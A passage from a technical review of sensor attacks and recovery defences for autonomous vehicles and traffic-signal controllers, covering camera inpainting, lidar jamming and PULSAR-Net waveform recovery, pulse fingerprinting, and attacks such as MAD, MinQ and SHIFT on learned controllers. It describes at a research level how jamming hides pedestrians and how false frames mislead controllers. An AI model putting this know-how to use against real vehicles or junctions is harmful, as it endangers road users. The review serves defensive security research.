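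Ma and colleagues broke that assumption by testing with a patch on every person. For the two detectors that work with ObjectSeeker, average mAP was 70.4 without ObjectSeeker and 49.7 with it. The guarantee doesn't cover this attack, so the results don't contradict it, but an attacker in a street can easily print a second patch. Estimates of the accuracy lost on clean images vary. With Faster R-CNN, Jing and colleagues measured a drop of 0.2 points and Ma and colleagues measured one of 7.7. The detector must also run separately on each masked copy. Choudhry and Das measured 145 milliseconds per run for YOLOv8, so 20 copies would take 2.9 seconds.

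### When the fill shows a road

*REVIVE*, the pipeline for vandalised cameras, directly tests hole-filling on driving scenes. Choudhry and Das drew five patterns of blockage over frames from BDD100K, a driving dataset: scattered specks, a central square, bands from the top, bands from the bottom, and squares at random positions. Each blockage covered 10–30% of the frame. In the detection test, *REVIVE* used a median filter for the 100 frames with specks and Stable Diffusion for the other 400.

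Stable Diffusion's fills cut recall from at least 0.70 to 0.339 on the 400 frames without specks, so the detector lost many objects that it had found despite the blockage. Comparing 0.339 with the 0.588 average for all unrepaired frames understates the damage, because that average includes the frames with specks, where recall was much lower. The 0.70 figure can be worked out from a second test, in which a quality gate kept a repair only if it didn't lower recall. With the gate, recall was 0.608 over all 500 frames and 0.725 over the 400, so it must have been about 0.14 on the 100 frames with specks. Recall on those 100 frames was no higher without repair, so the 400 unrepaired frames must have averaged at least 0.70.

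The detector also made about 1.4 false detections per repaired frame, compared with 0.4 per unrepaired frame, though some of these may have been real objects with badly placed boxes. In one scene with 14 objects, it reported 17 after Stable Diffusion filled a small square. With a central blockage, it found eight objects both before and after the repair, so the fill recovered none of the missing six. A fill that adds or omits an object can still look realistic, because a blockage could plausibly hide either a parked car or an empty lane.

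Copying the missing pixels from an earlier clean frame avoids inventing content, but the two frames must align almost exactly. A shift of two pixels lowered recall from 0.967 to 0.802, and a shift of 20 pixels lowered it to 0.595, hardly better than leaving the blockage alone. A moving car shifts the view by that much very quickly.

*REVIVE* wasn't tested against an attacker who adapted to it, or against blockages designed to mislead any part of it. Choudhry and Das also transferred 75 real masks of raindrops and dirt on windscreens to clean frames, and LaMa raised the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) on these from 0.70 to 0.84. The real masks make the shapes more realistic, but this is still a test of accidental damage. Someone who chose the blockage to erase a particular pedestrian could do at least as much harm.

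The quality gate prevented the repairs from making matters worse. The complete pipeline had a recall of 0.304 without the gate and 0.608 with it, because the gate rejected about three quarters of the repairs and used the blocked frame instead. But the gate compares the detections in the repaired frame with those in the clean original, which a car with paint on its lens doesn't have. Choudhry and Das leave a gate that works without the original to future work.

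## Can a jammed lidar scan be recovered?

Jamming adds light to a lidar's receiver, but the true reflection can still arrive. The lidar normally discards it and reports a false pulse instead. A defence that intervenes before the lidar discards the reflection may recover the real measurement, without having to generate a substitute.

### What false pulses do to a scan

A lidar fires a short laser pulse in a known direction and times the reflection. The distance to the object is

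d = c · t / 2

where c is the speed of light and t is the time for the round trip. A reflection that returns after 200 nanoseconds comes from 30 metres away. Each measurement gives one point, and the points from all directions form the point cloud.

A lidar receiver responds to any light of the right wavelength, so a jammer can send it rapid false pulses that are stronger than the true reflection. The affected points move to random distances or disappear. If these are the points that represent a pedestrian, the pedestrian disappears from the scan.

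Planting a false object is harder because the attacker has to match each pulse to the lidar's scan so that the false points form a recognisable shape. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) tested nine lidars and could plant a chosen shape on only one, an early model called the VLP-16. Many newer lidars randomise the timing of their pulses, so the attacker can't synchronise with them. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), an attack that plants false points to make a vehicle misjudge its own position, has the same limitation.

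Basic jamming doesn't need this synchronisation, and Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues found that it also works on newer lidars. Some of these use pulse fingerprinting, which accepts only pulses with the expected spacing. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues developed a version that removed at least 96% of the points in a 20-degree sector despite this check. They also tested basic jamming on a vehicle driving at 60 km/h. It hid objects in at least 96% of cases until the vehicle was 20 metres away, which they give as the braking distance. In a separate test, a car driven by the Autoware software failed to detect an SUV-sized object ahead.

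### Why the point cloud is not enough

For each direction, the lidar records the strength of the incoming light over time. This record is called the full waveform. The lidar's processor finds the strongest peak, converts its arrival time to a distance, and usually discards the rest.

Suppose the reflection from a car 30 metres away arrives after 200 nanoseconds and a stronger false pulse arrives after 340. The processor reports a point at 51 metres. That distance depends only on when the false pulse arrived, so it would be the same if the car were at 20 metres or absent. The waveform still has a smaller peak at 200 nanoseconds, so if a front end removes the false pulse, the strongest remaining peak gives the right distance.

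Yoshida and colleagues tried to clean jammed point clouds with two standard filters that delete isolated points. Almost no point in the jammed region had a neighbour within 5 centimetres, and neither filter restored any object. A generative model's reconstruction of the region would be a guess.

The true reflection can't always be recovered from the waveform. If it arrives at the same moment as a false pulse, removing the pulse may also remove the reflection. Very strong light can also saturate the receiver, so a weaker reflection leaves no visible peak.

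### How PULSAR-Net separates the pulses

PULSAR-Net, which Yoshida and colleagues published in April 2026, takes the waveforms of a whole scan as a tensor, here a three-dimensional table whose dimensions are the lidar's vertical channels, its horizontal directions and time. In their main setup, these dimensions have sizes of 32, 1,800 and 800. Each time step lasts one nanosecond, which corresponds to 15 centimetres of distance. The tensor has 46 million values, while the point cloud made from it has at most 57,600 distances.

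Many lidars fire several lasers at once and record each laser's reflection with a separate receiver. The attacker's beam is wider than the lidar by the time it arrives, so all the receivers record the same false pulses at the same time. True reflections usually reach the receivers at different times, because the lasers hit objects at different distances.

This signature is less distinctive when neighbouring lasers hit the same flat surface. Five adjacent beams spaced 0.2 degrees apart span only 42 centimetres at a distance of 30 metres, so all five can hit the back of one car and return together. A front end that removed whatever the receivers had in common would remove the car. PULSAR-Net can also use pulse strength, because false pulses come straight from a laser and are usually stronger and more uniform than reflections.

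The network is a U-Net that sorts every entry of the tensor into one of three classes: background, true reflection or attack pulse. Attention layers, which let the network compare distant parts of its input, run separately along the horizontal, vertical and time dimensions. They help it find pulses that several receivers recorded together. The network then produces a mask M_attack, with 1 where it found an attack pulse and 0 elsewhere, and applies it to the recorded waveforms A:

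Â = A ⊙ (1 − M_attack)

Finally, ordinary peak detection finds the strongest remaining peak in each direction and converts it to a distance.

Yoshida and colleagues first considered having the network output the cleaned waveforms directly. This worked less well because the network processes a reduced copy of the tensor, which has less detail. A mask can be enlarged and applied to the original waveforms, which keep their full resolution.

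The mask also limits how the reconstruction can go wrong. A diffusion model can generate a car that no sensor recorded, but PULSAR-Net can only select from the peaks in the recorded signal. It can still produce a false point if the mask misses an attack pulse, or lose a true reflection if the mask covers it.

A version of the network that processed each waveform on its own detected the attack pulses poorly, with an intersection over union of 0.066. The full network reached 0.910, so the method depends on comparing receivers.

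### Recovery under simulated jamming

Public driving datasets contain point clouds but not waveforms, and jamming a lidar in thousands of real street scenes would be impractical. Yoshida and colleagues therefore built their training data from two public datasets, KITTI and nuScenes. They turned each point back into a smooth pulse with the right delay and strength, then added false pulses and noise. They gave receivers that measure together the same false pulses. Each false pulse had a random strength and a small random time shift, so the network couldn't rely on a regular rhythm.

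The resulting datasets, KITTI-J and nuScenes-J, each have 1,000 training scenes and 100 test scenes, with jamming across the 90 degrees in front of the car. A point counts as recovered if it lies within half a metre of the original, measured along the beam. PointPillars and CenterPoint detect objects in point clouds.

The two baselines also use waveforms. Average subtraction computes the mean waveform of the receivers that measure together and subtracts it from each receiver's waveform. Neural DSP is a transformer network for processing waveforms under normal conditions, and Yoshida and colleagues adapted it to this task. The results below are for nuScenes-J.

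| Lasers at once | Defence | Points recovered | PointPillars mAP | CenterPoint mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | PULSAR-Net | 67.95% | 0.94 | 0.19 |
| 5 | None | 3.39% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 5 | Average subtraction | 38.26% | 1.54 | 0.00 |
| 5 | Neural DSP | 9.56% | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| 5 | PULSAR-Net | 86.13% | 63.26 | 58.69 |
| 110 | Neural DSP | 47.84% | 37.70 | 26.51 |
| 110 | PULSAR-Net | 86.32% | 65.52 | 59.00 |
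| Any | No jamming | – | 69.87 | 72.72 |

With five lasers firing at once, PULSAR-Net restored most of what the detectors had lost. PointPillars scored about 7 points lower than it did without jamming, and CenterPoint scored 14 points lower. The gap for PointPillars was larger on KITTI-J, where it scored 47.33, compared with 57.51 without jamming. Average subtraction did much better on KITTI-J than on nuScenes-J. With 25 lasers and a third detector, PV-RCNN, it scored 41.06, compared with 56.06 for PULSAR-Net.

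With a single laser, PULSAR-Net recovered two thirds of the points, yet detection failed almost completely. When Yoshida and colleagues removed the attention layers from the five-laser version, it recovered practically the same share (67.85%), but PointPillars still scored 25.01. The location of the wrong points must therefore matter as well as their number. An average over all points can stay high even when the few that make up a car are lost, just as PSNR can stay high when a pedestrian is missing.

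The single-laser result also limits which lidars the method suits. Guesmi and Shafique (2024), in *Navigating Threats*, list the specifications of nine lidars from 2016 to 2021, five of which fire one laser at a time. Those five include the VLP-16, on which an attacker could plant a chosen shape, and a device with a range of 9 metres. Yoshida and colleagues argue that most modern lidars are suitable and list three that fire 8, 16 and 32 lasers together. The manufacturer would also have to provide access to the waveforms.

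A network trained on nuScenes-J recovered 81.73% of the points on KITTI-J, close to the 89.90% recovered by one trained on KITTI-J itself. A network trained on KITTI-J recovered only 58.81% on nuScenes-J, compared with 86.13% for one trained on nuScenes-J. Yoshida and colleagues take the first result as a sign that the network has learned principles that hold for any lidar, but the second suggests that how well it generalizes depends heavily on the training data. They acknowledge that the network may also rely on artefacts of their simulation, which is why the physical tests matter.

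### Recovery from a real jammer

For these tests, Yoshida and colleagues worked with a lidar manufacturer on a sensor that outputs its waveforms and measures with 96 lasers at once. They jammed it with a known attack and ran the network trained on nuScenes-J without adapting it to the new sensor. The table gives mAP for four static scenes and three driving scenes, with 100 frames each.

| Scenes | Condition | PointPillars | CenterPoint | PV-RCNN |
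|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | No jamming | 49.7 | 67.1 | 44.0 |
| Static | Jamming, no defence | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Static | Jamming, PULSAR-Net | 49.8 | 69.4 | 49.8 |
| Driving | Jamming, no defence | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Driving | Jamming, PULSAR-Net | 50.7 | 63.1 | 53.8 |

This is strong evidence that the true reflections survive real jamming and that a network trained only on simulated waveforms can find them. In the static scenes, the detectors did at least as well as they had without jamming. Yoshida and colleagues suggest that the waveform adds information that normal processing misses, but the small gains could be due to chance, since there were only four scenes.

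In the reported tests, PULSAR-Net also recovered 92% of the vehicles that jamming had hidden in static scenes and 73% in driving scenes. Both figures are for CenterPoint, the best of the three detectors, and count a vehicle as found if the predicted and true boxes have an intersection over union of at least 0.4. The 3,106 vehicle labels come from 700 frames of seven scenes, so the same vehicles are counted many times and the number of distinct vehicles is smaller.

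The driving figure is hard to interpret because the researchers couldn't repeat a drive exactly with the jammer off, so they had no unjammed scan for comparison. Some of the missing 27% may be vehicles the detector would have missed anyway. Speeds were at most 30.5 km/h, about half the speed at which Sato, Suzuki and colleagues demonstrated their attack.

### Would recovery survive an attacker who knew about it?

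Yoshida and colleagues describe their simulated jamming as strictly stronger than known attacks, because its pulses are more frequent and less regular. But they chose the pulses' timing and strength at random rather than optimising them against PULSAR-Net. The physical jammer wasn't optimised against the network either, so all of their results are for attacks that weren't designed to defeat the reconstruction.

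An adaptive attack would search for a pulse pattern that makes the detector fail after PULSAR-Net has cleaned the scan. Researchers could test such an attack entirely in simulation. PULSAR-Net runs one network once per scan, so its gradients should be easier to compute than those of a diffusion purifier. BPDA could supply substitute gradients for the hard mask and the choice of the strongest peak.

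The attacker in such a test would have less freedom than one who can change every pixel of an image, because they can choose at most one pulse pattern per firing of the lidar. The jammed quarter of a nuScenes-J scan has 14,400 directions, which take 2,880 firings to cover with five lasers at once and 64 with 225. Increasing the number of lasers beyond five made almost no difference against random pulses, but it could matter more against optimised ones.

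All this assumes that the attacker can't send different pulses to receivers that measure at the same time. Yoshida and colleagues argue that doing so would require several beams, each no more than a millimetre wide, and that the attacker would have to keep every beam on its own receiver in a moving lidar from perhaps 100 metres away. At that distance, a millimetre corresponds to an angle of about 0.0006 degrees. The argument is convincing for a roadside attack on a passing car, but weaker for a close-range attack on a stationary one.

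Even if the assumption holds, the network may not be able to separate the pulses. Reflections from a wall can also reach neighbouring receivers together, so an optimised attack might exploit the resemblance between false pulses and flat surfaces. Nobody has reported trying this.

An attacker also wouldn't have to defeat the recovery everywhere. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (You, Xu and Demetriou, 2026) identifies which parts of a car contribute most to its detection and removes the points in those directions first. For cars 5 to 8 metres away, attacking 30 one-degree slices reduced PointPillars' recall to zero, compared with 50 slices when they were chosen at random. The method needed 25–50% fewer slices than earlier attacks that target the centre of an object. The experiment edited point clouds on a computer and fired no lasers, so it shows what the detectors depend on but not what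 an attacker could do on a road. Even so, an average recovery of 86% of points gives little assurance, because an attacker might be able to concentrate the remaining errors on one vehicle.

Recovery also needs to be tested against stronger simulated jamming. Yoshida and colleagues set the signal strength so that jamming succeeded at least 95% of the time without completely masking the true reflections. Their simulation also adds the true and false light together without modelling receiver saturation. In the physical tests, one sensor's reflections survived one jammer, but the results don't establish how much stronger the jamming could become before nothing was left to recover.

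PULSAR-Net is meant to run only after a separate detector has found jamming, so if the detector missed the jamming, the scan would not be repaired. Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge that they did not analyse false positives while driving. The mAP scores reflect false detections, but they don't measure how often PULSAR-Net leaves a ghost vehicle in the car's path, where it could cause sudden braking.

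### What detectors lose without recovery

If a lidar delivers only the damaged point cloud, the detector has to work from that. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) measured how well nine detectors do this. The benchmark simulates removed and planted points in 195 driving sequences from the Waymo Open Dataset. The altered scans come in blocks of 32, or about 3.2 seconds, that alternate with clean blocks.

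The simulated removal attack deletes most or all of the points in a sector 10 to 60 degrees wide around a chosen vehicle. The share of points removed and the chance that the attack works at a given distance both come from physical measurements by Sato, Suzuki and colleagues. Unlike the jammed points in nuScenes-J, the deleted points don't reappear at random distances.

The simulated attack plants an object by copying the lidar points of a real vehicle from another scene and placing them 15 to 20 metres ahead of the car. The planted vehicle has 100 to 1,000 points and can either keep a fixed distance from the car or stay in one place on the road as the car approaches. The simulation traces each laser beam so that the false vehicle hides what is behind it and nearer objects hide the false vehicle.

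The next table shows results for four of the detectors. The planted vehicle is the version with the most points and a fixed position on the road. An attack succeeds if no detection matches the target or if a detection matches the planted vehicle.

| Detector | Input | mAP, no attack | mAP, 20° removal | Targets hidden, 20° | Targets hidden, 60° | mAP, planted vehicle | Planted vehicles detected |
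|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | one scan | 65.7 | 62.4 | 100% | 77% | 65.2 | 32% |
| LoGoNet | one scan and a camera | 68.6 | 64.9 | 100% | 68% | 67.9 | 37% |
| MSF-8f | eight scans | 74.4 | 70.7 | 99% | 54% | 74.1 | 54% |
| PTT | 32 scans | 74.9 | 71.4 | 99% | 50% | 74.9 | 50% |

The attacks barely change the mAP scores. PTT detected half of the planted vehicles, but its mAP was unchanged because the score covers every object in the scene and the attack adds only one. Evaluations of recovery methods therefore have to report results for the attacked object as well as the overall mAP.

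The jammer hides fewer targets in the wider sector because it removes about 90% of the points there, whereas it removes all of them in the 20-degree sector. The stronger detectors can often recognise a vehicle from the remaining 10%. When no points remain, neither earlier scans nor LoGoNet's camera images help much.

Earlier scans help so little because the detectors rely mainly on the current one. In one removal test, PTT missed about 85% of targets during the attack but only about 10% once the current scan was clean, even though the other 31 scans it used had been recorded during the attack.

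Zhang and colleagues then added a memory module to a detector called PHiM. The module predicts which parts of the scene should contain objects and compares this prediction with the current scan before detection. With 60-degree removal, the share of targets hidden fell from 86.8% to 82.3%, but with 20-degree removal it stayed at 99.9%. The module also caused the detector to find planted vehicles more often in five of six settings, in one case raising the share detected from 24.4% to 30.2%.

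Across the nine detectors, those that better resisted object removal tended to be worse at resisting planted objects. Zhang and colleagues suspect the cause is a common training method that pastes vehicles from one scan into another, which may teach detectors to accept pasted vehicles as real. Their evidence is indirect and rests mainly on the memory module's failure to help against planted vehicles. They also note that the benchmark still needs to be checked against real laser attacks.

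### Marking the lidar's own pulses

PULSAR-Net recognises the attacker's pulses by their pattern. An alternative is to mark, or fingerprint, the lidar's own pulses so that the receiver can reject everything else. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues, 2026) presents a lidar chip designed to do this. Existing fingerprinting sends pairs of pulses with a random interval between them, but a rapid stream of false pulses can match the interval by chance. The new design also varies the relative strength of the two pulses.

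For each measurement, the lidar picks an interval Δt and a strength ratio r at random. It accepts a received pair, with measured values Δt′ and r′, only if

|Δt′ − Δt| ≤ τ and |r′ − r| ≤ ε

where τ and ε are small tolerances. Both pulses travel the same path and reflect off the same object, so they weaken by the same factor and their ratio stays the same. This holds only if the receiver isn't saturated. The attacker may know how the defence works but can't predict the random values for the next measurement.

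With a pedestrian 40 metres away, the defence raised the share of correct measurements under jamming from 0% to 73%. This is a share of measurements, so it isn't comparable with the 73% of vehicles that PULSAR-Net recovered during driving.

Nonaka and colleagues only emulated the full defence in their experiment. They scanned the scene twice indoors, at two laser strengths, and applied the check to the recorded data afterwards. They have not yet shown the chip doing this in real time. They tested one jamming attack, and note that additional defences would be needed against an attacker who relays the lidar's own pulses, since those pulses could carry the right marks.

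## What happens when a reconstructed observation drives a controller?

A controller's mistakes change what its sensors measure next, whereas an image classifier's mistakes don't affect what the camera records. If a traffic-signal controller keeps an approach on red because its sensors detect no cars there, cars queue up, and the queue remains after the sensors recover.

Suppose four cars arrive on each of a junction's two approaches every 20 seconds, and a green light lets up to ten cars through in that time. An attacker makes the east approach look empty for 200 seconds, so the north approach stays green and 40 cars queue on the east approach. Once the attack ends, the junction can clear at most two more cars than arrive in each 20-second interval, so the queue takes at least 400 seconds to disappear, twice as long as the attack lasted.

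Two functions describe a controller. A policy π is the rule that turns the state it receives into an action, or into a probability for each action. A value function Q(s, a) estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. With a reconstruction front end R, one cycle is

ŝₜ = R(s̃ₜ, hₜ), aₜ = π(ŝₜ), sₜ₊₁ drawn from P(· | sₜ, aₜ)

where sₜ is the true state, s̃ₜ is the observation that the attacker has altered, hₜ is the recent history, and P describes how the world responds. The front end changes only what the controller receives. As *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) sets out, a robust policy has to maximise the average of

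Σₜ γᵗ · r(sₜ, aₜ)

in which the action comes from the false observation but the reward r depends on the true state. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later rewards less weight. A reconstruction error that leaves the action unchanged costs nothing, while a small error at the wrong moment can affect every later term.

### Changing the action and lowering its value

The maximum action difference attack (MAD) looks for the observation within the perturbation budget that changes the policy's output most:

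maximise D(π(· | s) ‖ π(· | s̃)), subject to |s̃ᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ k for every entry i

D measures how far apart two sets of action probabilities are but doesn't account for the actions' consequences. If braking and coasting are almost equally good, MAD can use its whole budget to switch the car from one to the other.

In the minimum Q-value attack (MinQ), the attacker uses the value function to look for a harmful change to the observation. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning Against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Sun and Zheng, 2024) describes a version that minimises Q(s, π(s̃)), where s is the true state, s̃ is the false observation and π(s̃) is the action the controller takes in response. With a pedestrian on the crossing, braking might have a value of 8, coasting 7 and accelerating −100, so the attacker searches for an observation that makes the car accelerate.

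In *MDRC*, the defence for traffic signals, Li and colleagues define MinQ differently, as minimising Q(s̃, π(s̃)), which uses the false state both to choose the action and to evaluate it. An attacker could lower this value just by making the junction look congested, even if the controller still gave the green light to the right approach. Withstanding this attack is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than withstanding the version that uses the true state.

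MAD and MinQ choose one observation at a time, but an attacker who plans ahead can do more damage. Sun and Zheng point out that attacking a fixed policy is also a control problem, in which the actions are false observations and the reward is the controller's loss. The attacker can therefore train their own policy by trial and error, as the existing attack PA-AD does.

### Giving the controller several possible states

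Most front ends deliver one completed image, even when several scenes fit the measurements. Sun and Zheng instead give the controller a set M of possible true states, called a belief, and choose the action with the best worst case:

a = argmaxₐ min over s in M of Q(s, a)

Suppose M contains two possibilities, a road with a pedestrian and an empty road. Braking is worth 8 in both cases. Driving on is worth 10 if the road is empty and −100 if it isn't. Braking has the better worst case (8 rather than −100), so the car brakes. If the front end had delivered only the empty road, the car would have driven on. With the same M, the car also brakes when the road is actually empty.

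The controller can use earlier observations to shrink the set of possible states. At each step, it works out every state that could follow from the current set and the controller's last action, then keeps those that differ from the new observation by no more than the most the attacker could have shifted it. Suppose an attacker can shift a pedestrian's apparent distance from the kerb by up to 2 metres, and she moves at most 1 metre between frames. If the first frame shows her at 5 metres, she is between 3 and 7, and by the next frame between 2 and 8. If that frame shows her at 8 metres, she must also be between 6 and 10, which leaves only 6 to 8.

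An attacker who can shift her by more than the assumed 2 metres could push her true position out of the set. Sun and Zheng leave open how a strong attacker might exploit or manipulate the belief.

Computing the exact set of possible true states is impractical for large problems, so Sun and Zheng approximate it. When a few numbers describe the state, a recurrent network predicts several possible true states from the history. For images, their DP-DQN method uses a diffusion model to produce several purified versions of the current frame, and it doesn't need to know the attack budget. The set protects the pedestrian only if at least one of the purified images shows her.

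They tested the parts separately, in a simple grid world with continuous positions and in the video game Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21. The attacker used gradient descent in the grid world and a learned attack (PA-AD) in Pong, with large attack budgets in both.

| Test | Worst-case choice only | Inferred state only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | −71 | 45.7 | 176 |
| Pong | −21 | 18.8 | 19.3 |

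In Pong, purification alone provided nearly all of the protection. Changing each pixel independently produces images that the game could never display, and a diffusion model trained on real frames can remove those changes. In the grid world, the controller needed both parts of the defence, because most false positions are ones that the player could really occupy and a single observation usually doesn't reveal the attack. Sun and Zheng recognised the lack of realism as a fundamental limitation of existing attacks on images. Their Pong result therefore shows that DP-DQN withstands unrealistic frames, but not that it would withstand realistic false ones.

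They also prove a limit on how much value a simplified version of the method can lose. The limit is proportional to the attack budget and to (1 + γ)/(1 − γ)², which is 45 for γ = 0.8 and 19,900 for γ = 0.99. This factor grows with γ because errors can build up when future rewards count more heavily. The limit also grows with the number of possible states, so it gives no useful guarantee for images.

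### Predicting the state from the recent past

DMBP, which Yang and Xu published in 2023, uses a diffusion model to predict the true state from the altered observation, the controller's last action and the states the model has already reconstructed. It needs no change to the controller.

The model also uses its earlier reconstructions as input, which creates a second feedback loop. If it wrongly reconstructs an empty road, that error becomes part of the history for the next frame. The training loss, which *MDRC* also adopts, is meant to prepare the model for this. It adds the error in the current step to the errors in several following steps, where the model has to rely on its own predictions instead of the true states.

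*Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025) describes DMBP as robust to random noise and to the MAD and MinQ attacks, but identifies two practical weaknesses. Used on its own, DMBP needs the true initial state, and it did badly in tests where the observations carried an offset. An engineer also has to set the number of denoising steps by hand for each type and strength of noise. The paper reports the best result from a range of settings tried during testing, but an engineer can't tune a deployed controller this way without knowing which attack is coming.

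### Recovering traffic-sensor readings

MDRC applies the same idea to city traffic. Its model reconstructs a list of 20 or 32 numbers that describe traffic at a junction, using recent states and the last signal phase as context. When readings are noisy, it starts from the altered list and removes noise with DDIM, a sampler that skips most of the usual denoising steps. When channels are missing, it keeps the working ones and fills in the rest with RePaint.

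A model trained in one city may not work in another, so Li and colleagues use a training method called Reptile. It trains a separate copy of the model on each source city for a few steps, then moves the shared weights part of the way towards the average of the copies' weights. The shared model can run in a new city immediately or adapt to it with a little local data, such as 100 samples.

Li and colleagues simulated an hour of traffic on seven benchmarks based on real data, three from Jinan, two from Hangzhou and two from New York. They measured average travel time and compared MDRC mainly with RobustLight, an earlier diffusion defence. They report that MDRC reduced travel time by 6.77% on average under random noise and policy-aware attacks, and by 12.75% under sensor loss. The 12.75% reduction is relative to RobustLight. The 6.77% reduction appears to be as well, because its stated best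 case, 26.18%, matches that comparison.

The next table gives travel times in seconds for five individual cases. CoLight and MPLight are learned controllers, and MaxPressure follows a hand-written rule. The fixed timetable doesn't use sensor readings, so false ones can't affect it.

| Benchmark, controller and corruption | No recovery | RobustLight | MDRC | Fixed timetable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
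| Jinan 1, CoLight, MinQ | 521 | 388 | 286 | 428 |
| Hangzhou 1, CoLight, MAD | 755 | 323 | 352 | 496 |
| Hangzhou 1, MPLight, half the sensors lost | 868 | 825 | 395 | 496 |
| Jinan 1, MPLight, half the sensors lost | 1,046 | 878 | 867 | 428 |
| Jinan 2, MaxPressure, half the sensors lost | 1,210 | 756 | 912 | 369 |

Both diffusion defences do much better than no recovery, but MDRC's advantage over RobustLight depends on the type of corruption. Across the five Jinan and Hangzhou benchmarks, with the two learned controllers, MDRC did better in 36 of 40 comparisons under random noise but in only 17 of 40 under MAD and MinQ. The combined figure for its gain is 6.77%, but the average was about 10% under random noise and about 1% under MAD and MinQ (leaving out one evident misprint). That 1% comes from a single benchmark, Jinan 1. On the other four, MDRC was slightly worse than RobustLight on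 average.

The third row of the table shows the largest gain under sensor loss, 52.13%. In the fourth row, recovery barely helped, and travel took twice as long as under the fixed timetable. Li and colleagues tested 15 combinations of benchmark and controller with half the sensors lost, and the fixed timetable beat the controller with MDRC in six of them. A city that knew half its sensors had failed might therefore do better to switch to a fixed timetable.

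MDRC also failed on the New York benchmark Newyork_1 when it had no training data from that city and a quarter of the readings were masked. RobustLight gave shorter travel times there. Li and colleagues suspect the controller, which combines information from many junctions. If the front end recovers readings badly at several junctions, the errors can spread through the controller and increase congestion elsewhere. A controller that decides separately for each junction would not spread them. After adaptation to New York data, MDRC reached an average travel time of 1,091 seconds, compared with 1,119 without recovery and 1,099 with RobustLight.

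#### The hardware test

Li and colleagues also ran the system at a real junction with four roadside radars, a small computer beside the road, a server and a commercial signal controller. Over 9.16 hours and 32,389 control cycles, it produced a decision 99.79% of the time and never recommended a phase outside the signal plan. They estimate that processing takes about 38 milliseconds of each one-second cycle. This adds 28 milliseconds for recovery, which they timed separately, to the measured time for the rest of the system.

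The paper reports no attack during this run, so the run tests integration and speed but not security. A separate experiment used an hour of real readings from 12 detector channels, with half of them removed afterwards. MDRC recovered much of the missing pattern. This is good evidence that the model works on real traffic data, though only under simulated failure.

In the simulations, recovery took 32 to 38 milliseconds under random noise and 119 to 162 milliseconds under the MAD and MinQ attacks. RobustLight took 1.0 to 1.5 seconds under those two attacks, which is too long for a controller that acts every second.

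#### An attacker who includes the recovery model

The MAD and MinQ attacks on MDRC query the policy without using gradients, and they leave out the recovery model. They look for observations that would mislead the policy directly, but MDRC changes those observations first. A version of MAD adapted to the whole system would maximise

D(π(R(s, h)) ‖ π(R(s̃, h)))

Such a test wouldn't need gradients either. An attacker who could query the recovery model and controller together could estimate the effect of each of the 32 numbers by changing them one at a time, which takes 33 runs. At 28 milliseconds per run, this takes about a second, plus repeats if the recovery adds random noise, so testing MDRC this way appears to need little compute. Until somebody does, we can infer little from its results under MAD and MinQ about how it would perform against an attacker who knows it is there.

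Li and colleagues also assume that another system has already flagged the readings as suspect and triggered recovery. In the main experiments, they apply MDRC to every attacked observation, so no attack is missed. A supplementary test of sensor loss allows missed detections. With half the channels missing in Jinan 1, average travel time was 704 seconds without recovery, 485 when the detector found about 60% of the missing channels, and 386 when it found about 80%. The detector never raised a false alarm in this test, so the results don't cover an attacker who causes accurate sensors to be masked.

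### False frames that look real

DP-DQN and DMBP did well against attacks that add noise to each pixel. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that they did well because the attacks were weak. Even a fairly large change to every pixel leaves a pedestrian in the same place, and a diffusion model can remove the noise. Their attack, SHIFT, replaces the frame with a realistic picture of a different situation. In a driving simulator, it removed the pedestrians and bicycles from the image of a crossing.

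SHIFT uses a diffusion model of its own. The attacker trains it on ordinary play to generate the next frame from the previous four frames and actions. Left alone, it generates something close to the true next frame. During the attack, three influences shape each denoising step:

- The history keeps the frame consistent with what came before. The model predicts the noise once with the history and once without it, and combines the two predictions.
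- The victim's value function makes the frame harmful. The attacker moves the frame in the direction that lowers Q(s, π(s̃)), the true value of the action it will cause.
- An autoencoder trained only on clean frames keeps the result realistic. It reproduces familiar images well and strange ones badly, so the attacker changes the frame to reduce its reconstruction error.

The attack has two versions. SHIFT-O uses the true history, so most of the scene stays accurate while an object appears or disappears. SHIFT-I uses the false frames that the controller has already received, so it builds an imaginary sequence. In the crossing example, the car drives on in both versions, because SHIFT-O removes the pedestrian and SHIFT-I shows the car already past the crossing.

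Purification has little to correct in such a frame, because DP-DQN and DMBP move an observation towards images that could really occur, and the false frame already looks like one. SHIFT-I also exploits DMBP's reliance on earlier frames. DMBP used four of them in these tests, so once the attacker had replaced four in a row, all the earlier frames it relied on were false.

Sun and colleagues attacked an ordinary deep Q-network (DQN), three versions trained to resist perturbations (SA-DQN, WocaR-DQN and CAR-DQN), and the two diffusion defences. The next table gives average returns when SHIFT altered every frame. Each pair lists the SHIFT-O result first, then the SHIFT-I result.

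| Environment | DQN, no attack | DQN | DP-DQN | DMBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −21.0 / −21.0 | −20.6 / −21.0 | −14.0 / −20.6 |
| Freeway | 34.1 | 1.2 / 12.2 | 21.8 / 10.6 | 22.0 / 19.2 |
| BankHeist | 680 | 0 / 0 | 15 / 0 | 20 / 0 |
| RoadRunner | 13,500 | 0 / 0 | 220 / 0 | 240 / 0 |
| Doom | 75.4 | −354 / −318 | −116 / −303 | −185 / −302 |
| AirSim (driving) | 40.3 | 9.8 / 6.2 | 18.8 / 4.8 | 20.8 / 6.2 |

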